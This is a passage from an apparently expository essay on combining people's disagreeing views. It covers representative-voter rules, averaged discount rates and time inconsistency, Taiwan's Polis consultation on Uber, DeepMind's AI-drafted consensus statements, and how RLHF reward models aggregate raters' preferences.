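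Endriss and Grandi also sketch a proof that averages over all the members, which implies that a member chosen by lot will have, on average, no more than twice the compromise's total distance. The most representative member has the same guarantee, so the reason to prefer that member to a lottery is that they do at least as well in every population, and often much better. In the town, a randomly chosen voter's answers would have about 52 disagreements on average, compared with 42 for the most representative member.

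### Two ways to be the most representative

The member closest to the compromise isn't always the one with the smallest total distance to everyone. Endriss and Grandi's alternative, the majority-voter rule, returns the ballot closest to the issue-by-issue majority. In their 23-voter example from the first section, two camps of ten voters want different pairs of projects. The issue-by-issue majority rejects all five projects, which produces 46 disagreements in total with the voters' ballots.

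| Ballot returned | Distance to the majority set | Total disagreements with the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 only | 1 | 65 |
| Projects 2 and 3 only | 2 | 48 |
| Projects 4 and 5 only | 2 | 48 |

The majority-voter rule picks one of the two voters who want only project 1. The two large camps tie under the average-voter rule, so it picks someone from one of them. Either choice differs from the majority-voter rule's choice on three of the five projects.

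Neither choice is clearly right. If the first camp wins, its ten members get exactly what they want, but the ten in the other camp disagree with the result on four projects. If a voter who wants only project 1 wins, everyone in both camps disagrees with the result on three. The total distance is smaller if the camp wins, but the proof above guarantees only that the member closest to the compromise is at most twice as far from each person as the compromise is. A member of the camp can exceed that limit, since the two voters who want only project 1 are at a distance of 1 from the majority set and 3 from either camp.

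The majority-voter rule also doesn't account for the size of each majority. Projects 2 to 5 each failed by one vote, while project 1 had only 2 supporters out of 23. Including project 2 in the compromise would therefore add one disagreement to the total, and including project 1 would add 19. Each changes only one answer, so the two count equally under the majority-voter rule.

In the town with 41 voters, all three groups are one answer away from the majority set, so they tie under the majority-voter rule, even though their totals are 42, 60 and 62 disagreements. The majority set's total is 41, so the rule can pick a group with about 50% more disagreements. Endriss and Grandi are therefore mistaken when they state that both rules give at most a third more disagreements on three questions. Endriss's slides give that limit only for the average-voter rule. The limit of twice as many disagreements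 still holds for both.

The majority-voter and average-voter rules also differ when two groups merge. Endriss and Grandi describe two groups of 12 voters who cast the same ballots but in different numbers. Under the majority-voter rule, several ballots tie for first in each group, and "yes to everything" is the only one that wins in both. When the 24 voters are combined, a ballot that won in neither group beats it. This can't happen with the average-voter rule, because a ballot's total distance to the combined group is the sum of its distances to the two separate groups, so a ballot with the smallest total in both groups also has the smallest total overall.

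Endriss shows that returning the most common ballot can be almost as bad as a fixed dictatorship. Suppose ten people answer 100 questions. Eight of them each say no to a different one of the first eight questions and yes to all the rest. The other two both say yes to the first eight questions and no to the remaining 92. Their ballot is the only one that occurs twice, so it is the most common, but it has 744 disagreements with the group. Any of the other eight ballots would have 200, and the majority set has 192. In Los Angeles County in 1990, the most common ballot was blank, so this rule would have left all 28 propositions unanswered.

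## Economists' discount rates and consistency over time

A group can also contradict itself over time, by making a plan and later abandoning it even though no member has changed their mind. This can happen when the members discount the future at different rates and combine their views. Economists have studied the problem closely because governments need a single rate to judge projects such as sea walls, railways and cuts in carbon emissions. Their research is mainly about one kind of coherence, consistency over time.

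### What a discount rate does

A social discount rate converts a public project's future costs and benefits into present values. At 1.4% a year, preventing £1 million of damage 100 years from now is worth about £250,000 today. At 4.5%, it is worth about £12,000. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) attributes these two rates to the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, who disagreed about how much the world should do to slow climate change.

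A common formula for the rate, the Ramsey Rule, is:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less a benefit counts just because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 1.6%, the discount rate is 2.1%.

Growth has to be forecast, but choosing δ is largely an ethical judgment about future people, and choosing η can be one too. An article from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that it's hard to defend steeply discounting harms only because they happen later, but that people today may not owe large sacrifices to descendants who will probably be much richer. Other economists take the rate from market returns instead. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, review both approaches and find that both face criticism.

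### Weitzman's survey

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman emailed other economists with PhDs to ask what real interest rate (the rate after inflation) they would use for projects to limit climate change. The 2,160 replies ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4%, a median of 3% and a mode of 2%. He used them to construct a combined rate.

Weitzman didn't average the rates themselves. He averaged the discount factors, which are the present values of £1 received at a given time. With continuous compounding, someone who favours a rate rᵢ values £1 in H years at exp(−rᵢH) today. The combined rate R(H) is the one that gives the average of these values:

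exp(−R(H)H) = (1/n) Σ exp(−rᵢH)

The replies closely followed a gamma distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a long tail of high rates. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) fitted this curve to the positive replies and obtained the following schedule.

| Years until the benefit | Combined rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% |
| 30 | 3.29% |
| 100 | 2.41% |
| 400 | 1.27% |

The combined rate falls over time even if every economist favours a constant one. Over a long period, high rates reduce the value of £1 to almost nothing, so the average depends more and more on the economists who favour low rates.

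If we apply the formula to all the replies, including the negative ones, the combined rate eventually approaches the lowest, −3%. After 200 years, one reply of −3% has as much influence on the average as 2,981 replies of 1%, which is more than the number of people who took part.

### One person at 1% and another at 7%

Suppose only two people have to agree, a patient one who discounts at 1% and an impatient one who discounts at 7%. The table gives the value today of £1 received at various later dates. The combined rate is the rate at which the average of their two values is falling at each date.

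| Years from now | Patient person | Impatient person | Average | Combined rate at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 | 4.0% |
| 10 | £0.90 | £0.50 | £0.70 | 3.1% |
| 30 | £0.74 | £0.12 | £0.43 | 1.9% |
| 50 | £0.61 | £0.03 | £0.32 | 1.3% |
| 100 | £0.37 | £0.001 | £0.18 | 1.01% |

The combined rate starts halfway between the two people's rates and falls towards the patient person's, although neither person favours a falling rate. Weitzman's schedule gives the average rate over the whole period, which here is 2.3% for the first 50 years.

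How close the compromise is to each person depends on what we measure. After 50 years, its discount rate is 0.3 percentage points from the patient person's and 5.7 from the impatient person's. But the value it puts on £1 received at any date is exactly halfway between the values they put on it.

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the very long run as a "dictatorship of the patient". It calls the method intuitive because people with high discount rates barely care about the distant future, so the method gives more weight to those who do.

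But the impatient person still affects decisions about projects that cost money today. Suppose a project costs £1 now and pays off in 200 years. The patient person would want at least £7.39 back, and the impatient person would want about £1.2 million. The combined rule requires £14.78, twice the patient person's minimum. The patient person has almost all the influence only when both the cost and the payoff are far in the future.

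### A plan that the group later cancels

Suppose the same two people consider a project that would cost £1 million in year 50 and return £1.3 million in year 60. Using their average discount factors today, they find a net gain of about £48,000, so they approve it. If they repeat the calculation in year 50, again with equal weights, they find a net loss of about £89,000, so they cancel it.

Neither person has changed their mind about the project, which the patient one always wanted and the impatient one never did. Viewed from today, the patient person accounts for 95% of the combined value of money in year 50, because the impatient one values money that far away so little. When year 50 arrives and they start discounting from that date, each accounts for half.

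Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this pattern, called present bias, is unavoidable when a group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities and the members differ only in how they discount. The result requires at least two members with different discount rates to have positive weights. If the members' yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, an equally weighted sum multiplies the value of a benefit in year t by 1/(1 + t). Psychologists use this kind of discounting, called hyperbolic, to describe impulsive individuals, but every member of this group is consistent over time.

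In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv also asked people to choose on behalf of others. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and each recipient's rates for exchanging tokens into cash gave them an artificial discount factor. Someone with a factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. About three quarters of the people making the choices showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. No one had to wait for a reward, so the experiment isolates how people combine conflicting interests, but it doesn't show how they would behave when tempted to abandon a plan.

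### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The group could avoid present bias by using a constant rate, such as 4%, the average of the two people's rates. But it would then sometimes reject a project that both people want.

Suppose a project would bring in £2 million now, cost £10 million in 25 years and bring in £10 million in 50 years. Its net value today is £0.28 million at the patient person's rate of 1% and £0.56 million at the impatient person's rate of 7%. Both support it, the patient person for the money in year 50 and the impatient person for the money now. A planner using 4% would calculate a net loss of £0.33 million, because relative to the cost, the planner gives the early money less weight than the impatient person does and the late money less weight than the patient person does.

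Jackson and Yariv's theorem applies to people who share a single stream of consumption over time. Each has a constant discount factor and a smooth utility function that increases with consumption. Suppose the group ranks these streams using its own smooth utility function, which meets two conditions:

- **Unanimity:** the group prefers whatever all its members prefer (the Pareto condition again).
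- **Time consistency:** the ranking of two streams doesn't change if both are delayed by one period after the same starting consumption, and it doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

The group must then use one member's discount rate. If no two members have the same rate, the group's preferences must be identical to that member's. If several members share that rate but value consumption differently, the group can combine their preferences but must ignore everyone else's.

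The proof begins with an earlier result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group must have a single constant discount factor. If this factor is higher than every member's, the group will sometimes choose a larger, later benefit when everyone would rather have a smaller one sooner. If it is lower than every member's, the group can choose the smaller, sooner benefit when everyone would rather wait. If it lies between the members' factors without matching any of them, one can construct a project like the one above, which everyone wants and the group rejects. The group's factor must therefore equal some member's, and a similar argument shows that the group must also value consumption within each period as that member does.

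Jackson and Yariv call this a dictatorship, but the dictator can differ between populations. For example, a rule that always selects the person with the median rate meets both conditions. This makes it much like Endriss and Grandi's "generalised dictatorships".

In the *Fulminante* case, a coherent set of answers could be one that no justice held. Here, a compromise that is coherent and respects unanimity must match one member exactly, so the nearest-member distance is 0. The average distance may still be large, because the theorem doesn't limit how far that member is from everyone else.

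The number of dates matters too. With only two dates, the members disagree about a single trade-off between sooner and later, and Jackson and Yariv note that a group whose members differ only in patience can then safely use the average discount factor. As in Black's theorem, the difficulty begins when the group faces more than one independent question.

### Voting on plans

A majority vote on the discount rate would normally select the median rate. Voting on consumption plans can give a different result, as in this example based on one by Jackson and Yariv. Three people have discount factors of 0, ½ and 1, and each plan specifies consumption in three successive periods.

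| Plan | Value with factor 0 | Value with factor ½ | Value with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. The person with the median discount factor likes A best, but the other two both prefer B to A. Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members differ only in their discount factors, and no majority shares one, there is always some set of plans that produces a cycle like this.

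### Ways around the theorem

Jackson and Yariv's time consistency condition requires more than that a group keep its plans. In the example of the cancelled project, the two people could keep discounting from the original date. In year 50 they would then give the patient person 95% of the weight and the impatient person 5%, so they would still approve the project. The group's discount rate would depend on the calendar date, but the group would never reverse a plan.

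*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* takes a related approach, representing a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions instead of one. In practice, it is hard to persuade people to accept the old weights. Someone impatient in year 50 may care a lot about that year, but would have only 5% of the weight because an impatient person 50 years earlier cared little about it.

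Milgrom (2024), in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*, considers a group that observes its circumstances in each period and takes an action that affects the next. Efficiency requires the patient members to have more and more influence over later decisions, but a policy that always treats the same circumstances in the same way can't shift influence over time. Such a policy can therefore be efficient only if it is one member's favourite.

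Governments face a version of this problem. Freeman and Groom report that by 2014 the UK, France, Norway and Denmark all recommended discount rates that fall with the time horizon. If officials restart such a schedule at year zero whenever they reassess a project, they could cancel one that their predecessors approved, even if every forecast was correct.

Another response is to question whether people's views are fixed. *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner, 2020) models planners who are unsure of their ethical views and accept that those views may change. Each planner still has their own theory of how to value the future, but they all agree on the long-run discount rate. Someone who expects to consider other views, and who gives weight to their own future judgments, has a reason to take those views into account now.

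*Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (Jaakkola and Millner, 2020) estimates how much difference this could make. If planners allow for a change of view once every 40 years, the range of their estimates of the social cost of carbon (the damage from emitting another tonne) narrows by a factor of 4.6. This result comes from a model, not from observing economists change their minds. It also depends on people giving weight to views they don't yet hold, which someone certain of their ethical position might refuse to do.

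### Values or forecasts

Freeman and Groom point out that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. Some economists may have reported an ethical view, while others may have predicted future interest rates. Weitzman also invited them to answer with a "gut feeling", so they could have had many different reasons for their answers.

If the replies were forecasts, their errors would partly cancel out, and asking more economists would make the combined forecast more accurate. A wide spread of replies would then be a poor reason for a steeply falling rate. Freeman and Groom find that even if the 2,160 replies contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. The social cost of carbon is three times as high under his method.

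If the replies were ethical views, asking more people would only measure the disagreement more accurately. Averaging discount factors would then be one possible compromise, and a majority vote, which would favour the median, would be another. Gollier (2014) also argues in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that no social preference in the standard framework supports Weitzman's method in general.

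### Which rates experts would accept

Drupp and colleagues asked these questions separately in a 2014 survey. They contacted 627 economists who had published relevant work in leading journals and received numerical answers from 185. The economists gave their own values for pure time preference, growth and the other parts of the Ramsey Rule. They also recommended a discount rate for public projects with effects over more than 100 years, and gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

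The recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%. The median and the mode were both 2%, and 77% of the experts found 2% acceptable, a larger share than for any other rate. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

This is much stronger evidence of acceptability than Weitzman's survey, which asked only for a favoured rate. But no single rate could satisfy everyone, because some experts' lowest acceptable rates were above others' highest. Drupp and colleagues also report that 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, though they didn't all accept the same one.

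The agreement on 2% also didn't extend to the reasons for it. The earlier Ramsey Rule example used the survey's median answers and gave 2.1%. Applying the formula to each expert's own answers and then taking the median gives 3%. As with a court's reasons and verdict, the result can depend on whether we combine the parts or the conclusions.

Only 36 experts recommended exactly the rate their own answers implied. The others weren't necessarily inconsistent, because many thought the formula was too simple. Some wanted a lower rate because growth is uncertain or because natural goods may become scarcer. Others wanted a higher rate because public money could earn more elsewhere. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, a later survey, found a similar kind of agreement between the two professions.

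The 77% figure describes specialists who chose to answer, and they were not very diverse. Of those whose details Drupp and colleagues could identify, 167 were men and 16 were women, and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. Experts in Europe recommended an average rate of 1.91%, while those elsewhere recommended 2.60%. The survey also asked for a single long-term rate, so we can't tell how many would have accepted a falling schedule like Weitzman's. Nor could it include the people who will live with the results in 100 years.

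## Consensus statements that no participant wrote

In 2015, Taiwan's government asked the public whether UberX, a service in which people drive passengers in their own cars, should follow the same laws as taxis. It used vTaiwan, an online consultation it had set up with g0v, a network of volunteer programmers. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, described the outcome in a 2016 post called *Uber responds to vTaiwan's coherent blended volition*. "Coherent blended volition" is Goertzel and Pitt's term for a blend that the parties agree includes the essentials of their own views.

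The survey on discount rates asked economists which rates they would accept and which one they favoured. The Uber consultation, and later experiments in which AI systems wrote statements for small groups, asked people whether they agreed with a text they had not written. These cases mainly test how wide people's acceptance ranges are. They offer little evidence about coherence, because people judged each statement or question separately.

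### How Polis finds shared statements

vTaiwan held the discussion on Polis, an open-source program. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how their software works. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Polis records these votes as 1, −1 and 0, so each participant's votes form a value set. It reduces the votes to the two dimensions that capture the most variation, places everyone on a map and divides them into groups of people who are close together.

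To find statements with support across groups, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. A statement that 95% of the large group and 20% of the small group support has 87.5% support overall, but it scores only 0.19. A statement that 75% of each group supports scores 0.56. The second statement is further from voters' views on average, since more of them disagree with it, but most people in each group support it.

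The map is less precise than it looks because most of the possible votes are missing. Moats and Tseng report in *Sorting a Public?* that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements about Uber, an average of about 27 votes each, or 14% of the statements. Polis replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. This puts people who voted on only a few statements near the centre, so Polis then moves them outwards to compensate. Someone may still appear near the centre either because they hold middling views or because they skipped most of the statements.

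Polis also always divides participants into two to five groups, so it can't find that everyone belongs to a single group. It found four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two from the third day onwards. Moats and Tseng note that the final map looks like a single spectrum with two poles, and that many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's prices and service. They suspect that showing participants two separate groups may have hardened the division. The two groups are therefore only weak evidence that opinion was clustered.

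### What people agreed on and what became law

Nishio's *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* includes translated extracts from Tang's post. Early in the consultation, cancelling Uber's company registration in Taipei had 75% support in one group, which made up 45% of the participants. People outside that group were more likely to say they preferred Uber to a taxi when they weren't in a hurry.

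According to Tang, the eventual consensus was that Uber drivers had to pay taxes, display their registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. Supporters of Uber could accept these terms, which addressed some of its opponents' complaints without requiring anyone to decide whether Uber is better than a taxi.

All three terms resemble statements that a moderator entered about two weeks before official voting began. In the list that Moats and Tseng published, the moderator's statements include that Uber cars should be clearly marked, drivers should have insurance and the company should pay tax where it operates. Participants later wrote their own statements about insurance. The support for the terms may have been just as real, but the similarity makes it less likely that the blend emerged from the discussion. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people with opposing views to do the blending themselves,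 whereas Polis participants are asked to write statements that stand alone and not to reply to each other.

Moats and Tseng say that the transport ministry revised several regulations after the consultation. Tang later said that under the revised rules, Uber operates as a registered taxi fleet that doesn't undercut taxi meters, taxis no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high, and people in rural areas can form cooperatives that use the same rules. Most of these changes go beyond the three agreed terms. As with the packages of propositions in California, people's votes on separate statements don't show whether they would have accepted the whole law.

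In May 2019, Uber said it was "extremely disappointed" that the ministry had gone ahead with a new regulation despite 7,000 public comments, and complained of the burden on drivers and small rental firms. That is hard to reconcile with Tang's claim that Uber became a taxi company because of social norms and not because the government forced it to. Tang has also said that vTaiwan's existing process didn't work for Uber, because the process's legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing. The law wasn't a coherent blended volition if every party has to accept one and Uber counts as a party.

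The consultation shows that people who disagree about a company can agree on conditions for it. But the participants had chosen to take part, and vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the introduction to the poll, described the poll to them as a way to find diverse groups and shared opinions, not to measure how many people held each one. We therefore can't infer from the consultation what share of Taiwan's population would have accepted the three terms.

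### A model that drafts the statement

Polis selects from statements people have written, but in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes new ones. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, recruited 3,211 people in the UK through a crowdsourcing site and put them in small groups. Each person wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to tax unhealthy foods. The model drafted 16 statements from these paragraphs, and a second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft. The system then chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

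One published example concerns whether to lower speed limits. The first participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model wrote that current limits are appropriate, but that the country needs stricter enforcement near places like schools and more education about how speeding affects fuel use and pollution. Nobody had mentioned education. The statement includes the second participant's concern about pollution but contradicts their view that limits should be lower, and it omits the first participant's wish to reduce some limits.

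About half of the questions divided the group that discussed them. In 40.8% of those cases, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Bakker and colleagues also tried choosing the draft that would do best with the least satisfied member, but found no reliable difference in the average or lowest agreement. In the European values data, giving outliers more weight did change the result. One possible reason is that in Bakker and colleagues' study, each rule chose from the same 16 drafts.

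### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) added a round of criticism. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Their experiments had 5,734 participants in total, all UK residents, usually in groups of five.

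For each question, the members of a group spent five minutes privately writing their opinions. One model drafted 16 statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picked a winner from the predicted rankings. This method can resolve circular majorities and prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. The system repeated the process to produce several statements, and the members ranked these themselves. They then criticized the winner in writing, the system produced revised statements, and the members ranked those too. Last, they chose between the winning original statement and the winning revised one.

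Participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68% of the time. They may have just favoured a text they had worked on, so another 245 participants wrote criticisms and then compared statements that took account of those criticisms with statements that ignored them. The groups still preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

After the discussions, more people in each group were on the same side. The gap between the shares for and against a position grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. No such change occurred among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. However, opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so mediation in general may be the cause.

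The same team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Because support on asylum crossed 50%, a majority set computed after the discussions could differ from one computed before them, and a statement on asylum close to people's final views might be further from their original ones.

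### The group's text against a member's own

The two papers include three comparisons between a group statement written by AI and a text written by a person.

| Compared with | Share preferring the AI's statement |
|---|---|
| A statement by a human mediator | 56% |
| The other member's opinion that the participant liked best | 65%, or 59.5% on unfamiliar topics |
| The participant's own original opinion | 66.6% |

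The comparison with mediators came from 75 groups in which one participant, who was not a professional mediator, received training and the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Because these mediators were trying to write for the whole group, the comparison measures how well people and machines write compromises. It is little evidence of whether a compromise is closer to people's views than one member's view is.

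Bakker and colleagues' comparison of the model's statements with other members' opinions is more relevant. The 375 participants were in groups of four, and each rated three statements from the model and the three opinions written by the rest of their group, without knowing who had written them. In roughly a third of cases, or two fifths on topics new to the model, participants didn't rate their favourite statement above their favourite opinion. So they often liked another member's opinion at least as much as the compromise, even though that member hadn't been trying to please anyone else.

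But nobody rated their own opinion, so the average rating of a member's text leaves out its writer, who is a quarter of the group and almost certain to agree with it. Each participant could also have a different favourite. The experiment didn't test whether the group as a whole would prefer the model's statement to the opinion of its most representative member, the comparison that Endriss and Grandi's average-voter rule suggests.

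In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, participants chose whether the final group statement or their own original opinion better expressed their current view. No compromise can be closer to a person's values than their own position. So anyone who chose the group statement must have changed their mind, found that it expressed their view better than their own paragraph did, or judged it on something other than how close it was to their view.

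Changes of mind don't explain all of the choices. Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds and chose the group statement in 66.6%, so in at least 26.9% of rounds, someone who reported no change of view still chose the group statement. Participants' opinions averaged 65 words, while the machine's statements in the mediator experiment averaged 126. Some people probably preferred the group statement because it was fuller or better written, or because it contained points they agreed with but hadn't thought of.

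### What happened to minority views

Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". Members who started in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the statements it wrote after the criticisms.

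In our terms, the first statements were close to the mean of the members' positions, whereas issue-by-issue majority would have given the minority no weight. The revised statements were slightly closer to the minority than the mean was. On a scale with the majority at 1 and the minority at −1, the first statement is at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28, and nobody holds either position.

This measure is rough, since a text's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with the writer's stated position and so accounts for only 41% of the variation. It also doesn't distinguish a real compromise from a statement that avoids the question, because both can land near the middle. Outside readers thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view slightly better than the human mediators' did, and found no clear difference in whether the two sets of statements included the minority's view.

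The minority also had more influence over the wording than over people's opinions. Among rounds in which the group began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32% and the minority in 20 to 26%. A minority may lose some of its members even when the final text includes its reasons.

### Criticism and later systems

Most of the evidence still comes from the original team. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the Habermas Machine paper, notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well such systems perform. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. On that definition, endorsing a statement is not meant to show that it matches someone's values.

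*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections. Volpe argues that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the most widely acceptable text may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing the training data, target and aggregation method already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. For example, a system rewarded for agreement isn't rewarded for writing that the group is deeply divided, unless its members would endorse that statement.

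Some people may reject the process before they see any statement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study didn't show them any AI-written statements, but Tessler and colleagues' participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements they were shown. If sceptics tend to stay away, endorsement among those who take part will overstate acceptance in the whole population.

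Newer systems use models for more of the work. Wright's slides on Polis 2.0 describe reports written by a language model, and plans for models to help moderate and write statements. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying takes more time than most people have. Agreement among the representatives would be only a prediction that the people themselves would agree. *Habermolt* also mentions methods that select several statements to represent different opinions in proportion to their support, so that no single text has to suit everybody.

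### Why people endorse a group statement

When a group is split over a yes/no question and everyone then endorses the same text, the text can't give both sides the answer they started with. It may be vague or leave out the disputed question, or some people may have changed their minds. Others may accept losing on that question because the text includes what they care about most.

Vagueness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Bakker and colleagues sometimes secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members agreed less with the resulting statements, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. If the statements had been vague enough to suit anyone, leaving out those opinions wouldn't have reduced agreement. Outside readers also found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators',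 though a mostly clear statement can still be vague on the issue that divides the group.

Polis gives low scores to statements that divide the groups, so its results tend to leave out disputed questions. Leaving these out can make an aggregate look much closer to people's values than it is, and so can adding undisputed questions to a list. The Uber consultation left out less than this might suggest, because its three terms gave the government something to act on. The published ratings of the AI-written statements don't show whether those statements compromised on disputed questions or left them out. Researchers could find out by asking readers which policy a statement commits the group to.

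Tessler and colleagues measured participants' positions before and after discussion and found that some had changed. Such changes can't be the only reason people endorsed the results, because Bakker and colleagues' participants endorsed group statements without any round of criticism, and many of Tessler's participants preferred the group's text without reporting any change in their views.

Neither experiment can show whether the statements succeeded by including what each side cared about most. Tessler and colleagues asked people how important each question was to them, but that doesn't reveal which parts of an answer they considered essential. Polis didn't record importance, although Moats and Tseng report that its developers have considered letting participants mark a statement as important, so Tang's description of the Uber result as a coherent blended volition goes further than the votes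 support. The votes show that people in both groups agreed with the same statements, but a taxi driver could agree that Uber should pay tax and still think the result left out the main issue, whether Uber should be there at all.

Two other explanations are hard to rule out. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred their model's statements, and suggest that the statements may have been better written. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if they don't fully agree with it. They did ask participants whether they personally agreed, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. In a fairer test of closeness, a model would rewrite each member's opinion to the same length and standard as the group statement, and the whole group would then rate them all.

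## Language models trained on many people's judgments

The Habermas Machine wrote each statement for a small group, whose members then judged it. Chatbot developers collect judgments from many more people and use them to train one model that answers everybody, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF mainly helps test how to measure whether a compromise is close to people's actual values, and what happens when their opinions fall into clusters. It makes the compromise partly coherent automatically, because it scores all answers on a single scale and so can't produce a circular ranking.

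### From comparisons to a score

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for training a language model on people's judgments. A model that has already learned to write produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

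The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scored answer is 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

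The formula describes one person who sometimes makes mistakes. If raters really disagree, fitting the formula treats their disagreement as that person's mistakes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The mythical user's preferences may not match any rater's.

### A Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the compromise a reward model learns from many raters' comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn at random with equal chances, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In an election, the Borda count gives each candidate points for their place on each ballot.

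At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Predicted wins increase with the score, so an answer that wins more often has a higher score.

Suppose half the raters rank four answers A, B, D, C and the other half rank them C, B, D, A. A first place earns 3 points and a last place earns none.

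| Answer | Points from the first half | Points from the second half | Average | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

B gets the highest fitted score, though it is nobody's first choice. The scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and C, and −0.53 for D. The mythical user therefore prefers B to A 63% of the time and B to D 74% of the time, while half of the real raters prefer B to A and all of them prefer B to D.

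We can measure the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs they order differently. The two halves disagree on five of the six pairs. The compromise ranking B, A, C, D differs from the first half's on two pairs and from the second half's on three, so its average distance is 2.5. Each half's own ranking has the same average, since it is 0 from itself and 5 from the other. Average distance therefore gives no reason to prefer the compromise to either half's ranking. The best argument for B is that everyone may find their second choice acceptable, but we can't tell from a ranking which options a person finds acceptable.

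B's lead also depends on D being on the list, since the other three answers tie without it. Adding paraphrases of an answer can also change the result, and language models produce many paraphrases. If we add a paraphrase of A that both halves rank just below A, then A ties with B. With two such paraphrases, A wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers then have to choose a measure of how similar two answers are, much as Goertzel's proposal required a metric for values.

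According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair before they fit the scores. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. If the first half had 51 of 100 raters, A would win every contest, even though the other 49 rank it last. Under the Borda count, B would still win easily. This data-cleaning step can therefore decide whether a compromise or the larger camp's favourite wins.

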